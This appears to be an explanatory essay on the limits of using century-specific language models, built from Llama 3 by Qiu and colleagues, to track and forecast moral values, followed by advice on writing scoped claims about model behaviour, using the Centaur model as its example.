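Suppose people rejected an answer in one century (−1) and preferred it in the next (+1). Adding that change of 2 to the latest value of 1 gives a forecast of 3, a strong preference. In every comparison that Qiu and colleagues report, this method did worse than at least one alternative, either following current values or using a more elaborate forecast. Some of the margins were small, and the researchers describe the results as exploratory.

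The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable, but they acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Every model started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so the similarity may come from there. The researchers also had a small modern model clean up the old texts and translate them into present-day English, which could have removed some older ideas. Some of the questions also fit earlier centuries poorly. For example, most people in 1250 would have been puzzled by one that asks what a student should do after missing a graded assignment.

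The text comes from a narrow group of writers. Nearly all of it is in English, and legal documents make up about 69 per cent of the characters, based on the document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues give. The mix of sources also changes over time. Religious content peaks in the sixteenth century, which fits the Reformation, but some of the peak could reflect which books survive from that century. Qiu and colleagues warn that changes in the mix of sources may bias their results.

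A record like this can show when writers began to condemn a practice, what arguments they used and when the law changed. It is much weaker evidence of when people in general began to think the practice wrong. Qiu and colleagues give the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress, and a reader relying on a corpus would probably date the change to the campaigns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Enslaved people had reason to condemn slavery long before that, but very few could publish their views. Some apparent changes in human values may therefore reflect changes in who was able to write.

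Qiu and colleagues point out that the method also has difficulty with entirely new moral ideas. A forecast extends preferences that earlier writers expressed, so it has no basis for predicting views on a question nobody had yet thought of.

### Writing a claim with a scope

Developers who describe a new model and its test results in a model report could also state whose behaviour each claim covers. Neuman and Coleman cite similar proposals for datasets. Dataset makers would publish what the data contain, how they collected them and what they are for, and would check the data against the population they are meant to represent. A claim about behaviour needs the same details, along with the task people performed and the alternative the model beat.

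The sentence that Centaur "robustly captures human behavior" could become:

> Centaur predicted participants' choices better than specialised models did in almost every psychology experiment we compared, when tested on data held back from training. Our data cover about 60,000 participants and 160 experiments, all of which we described to the model in words. The participants lived mainly in countries A and B and took part between years C and D. We make no claim about people who cannot read, small-scale societies or other periods.

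The developers would replace the letters with facts. The result is still impressive in the longer version, and a researcher could now test whether it holds for people outside those countries.

People who quote a claim tend to drop its qualifications, so the main clause should name the population. A journalist who shortens the new version will probably still write that the model predicts what participants do in experiments. If the paper's summary uses the phrase "human behavior" and the countries are listed in an appendix, the journalist will write that the model predicts what humans do.
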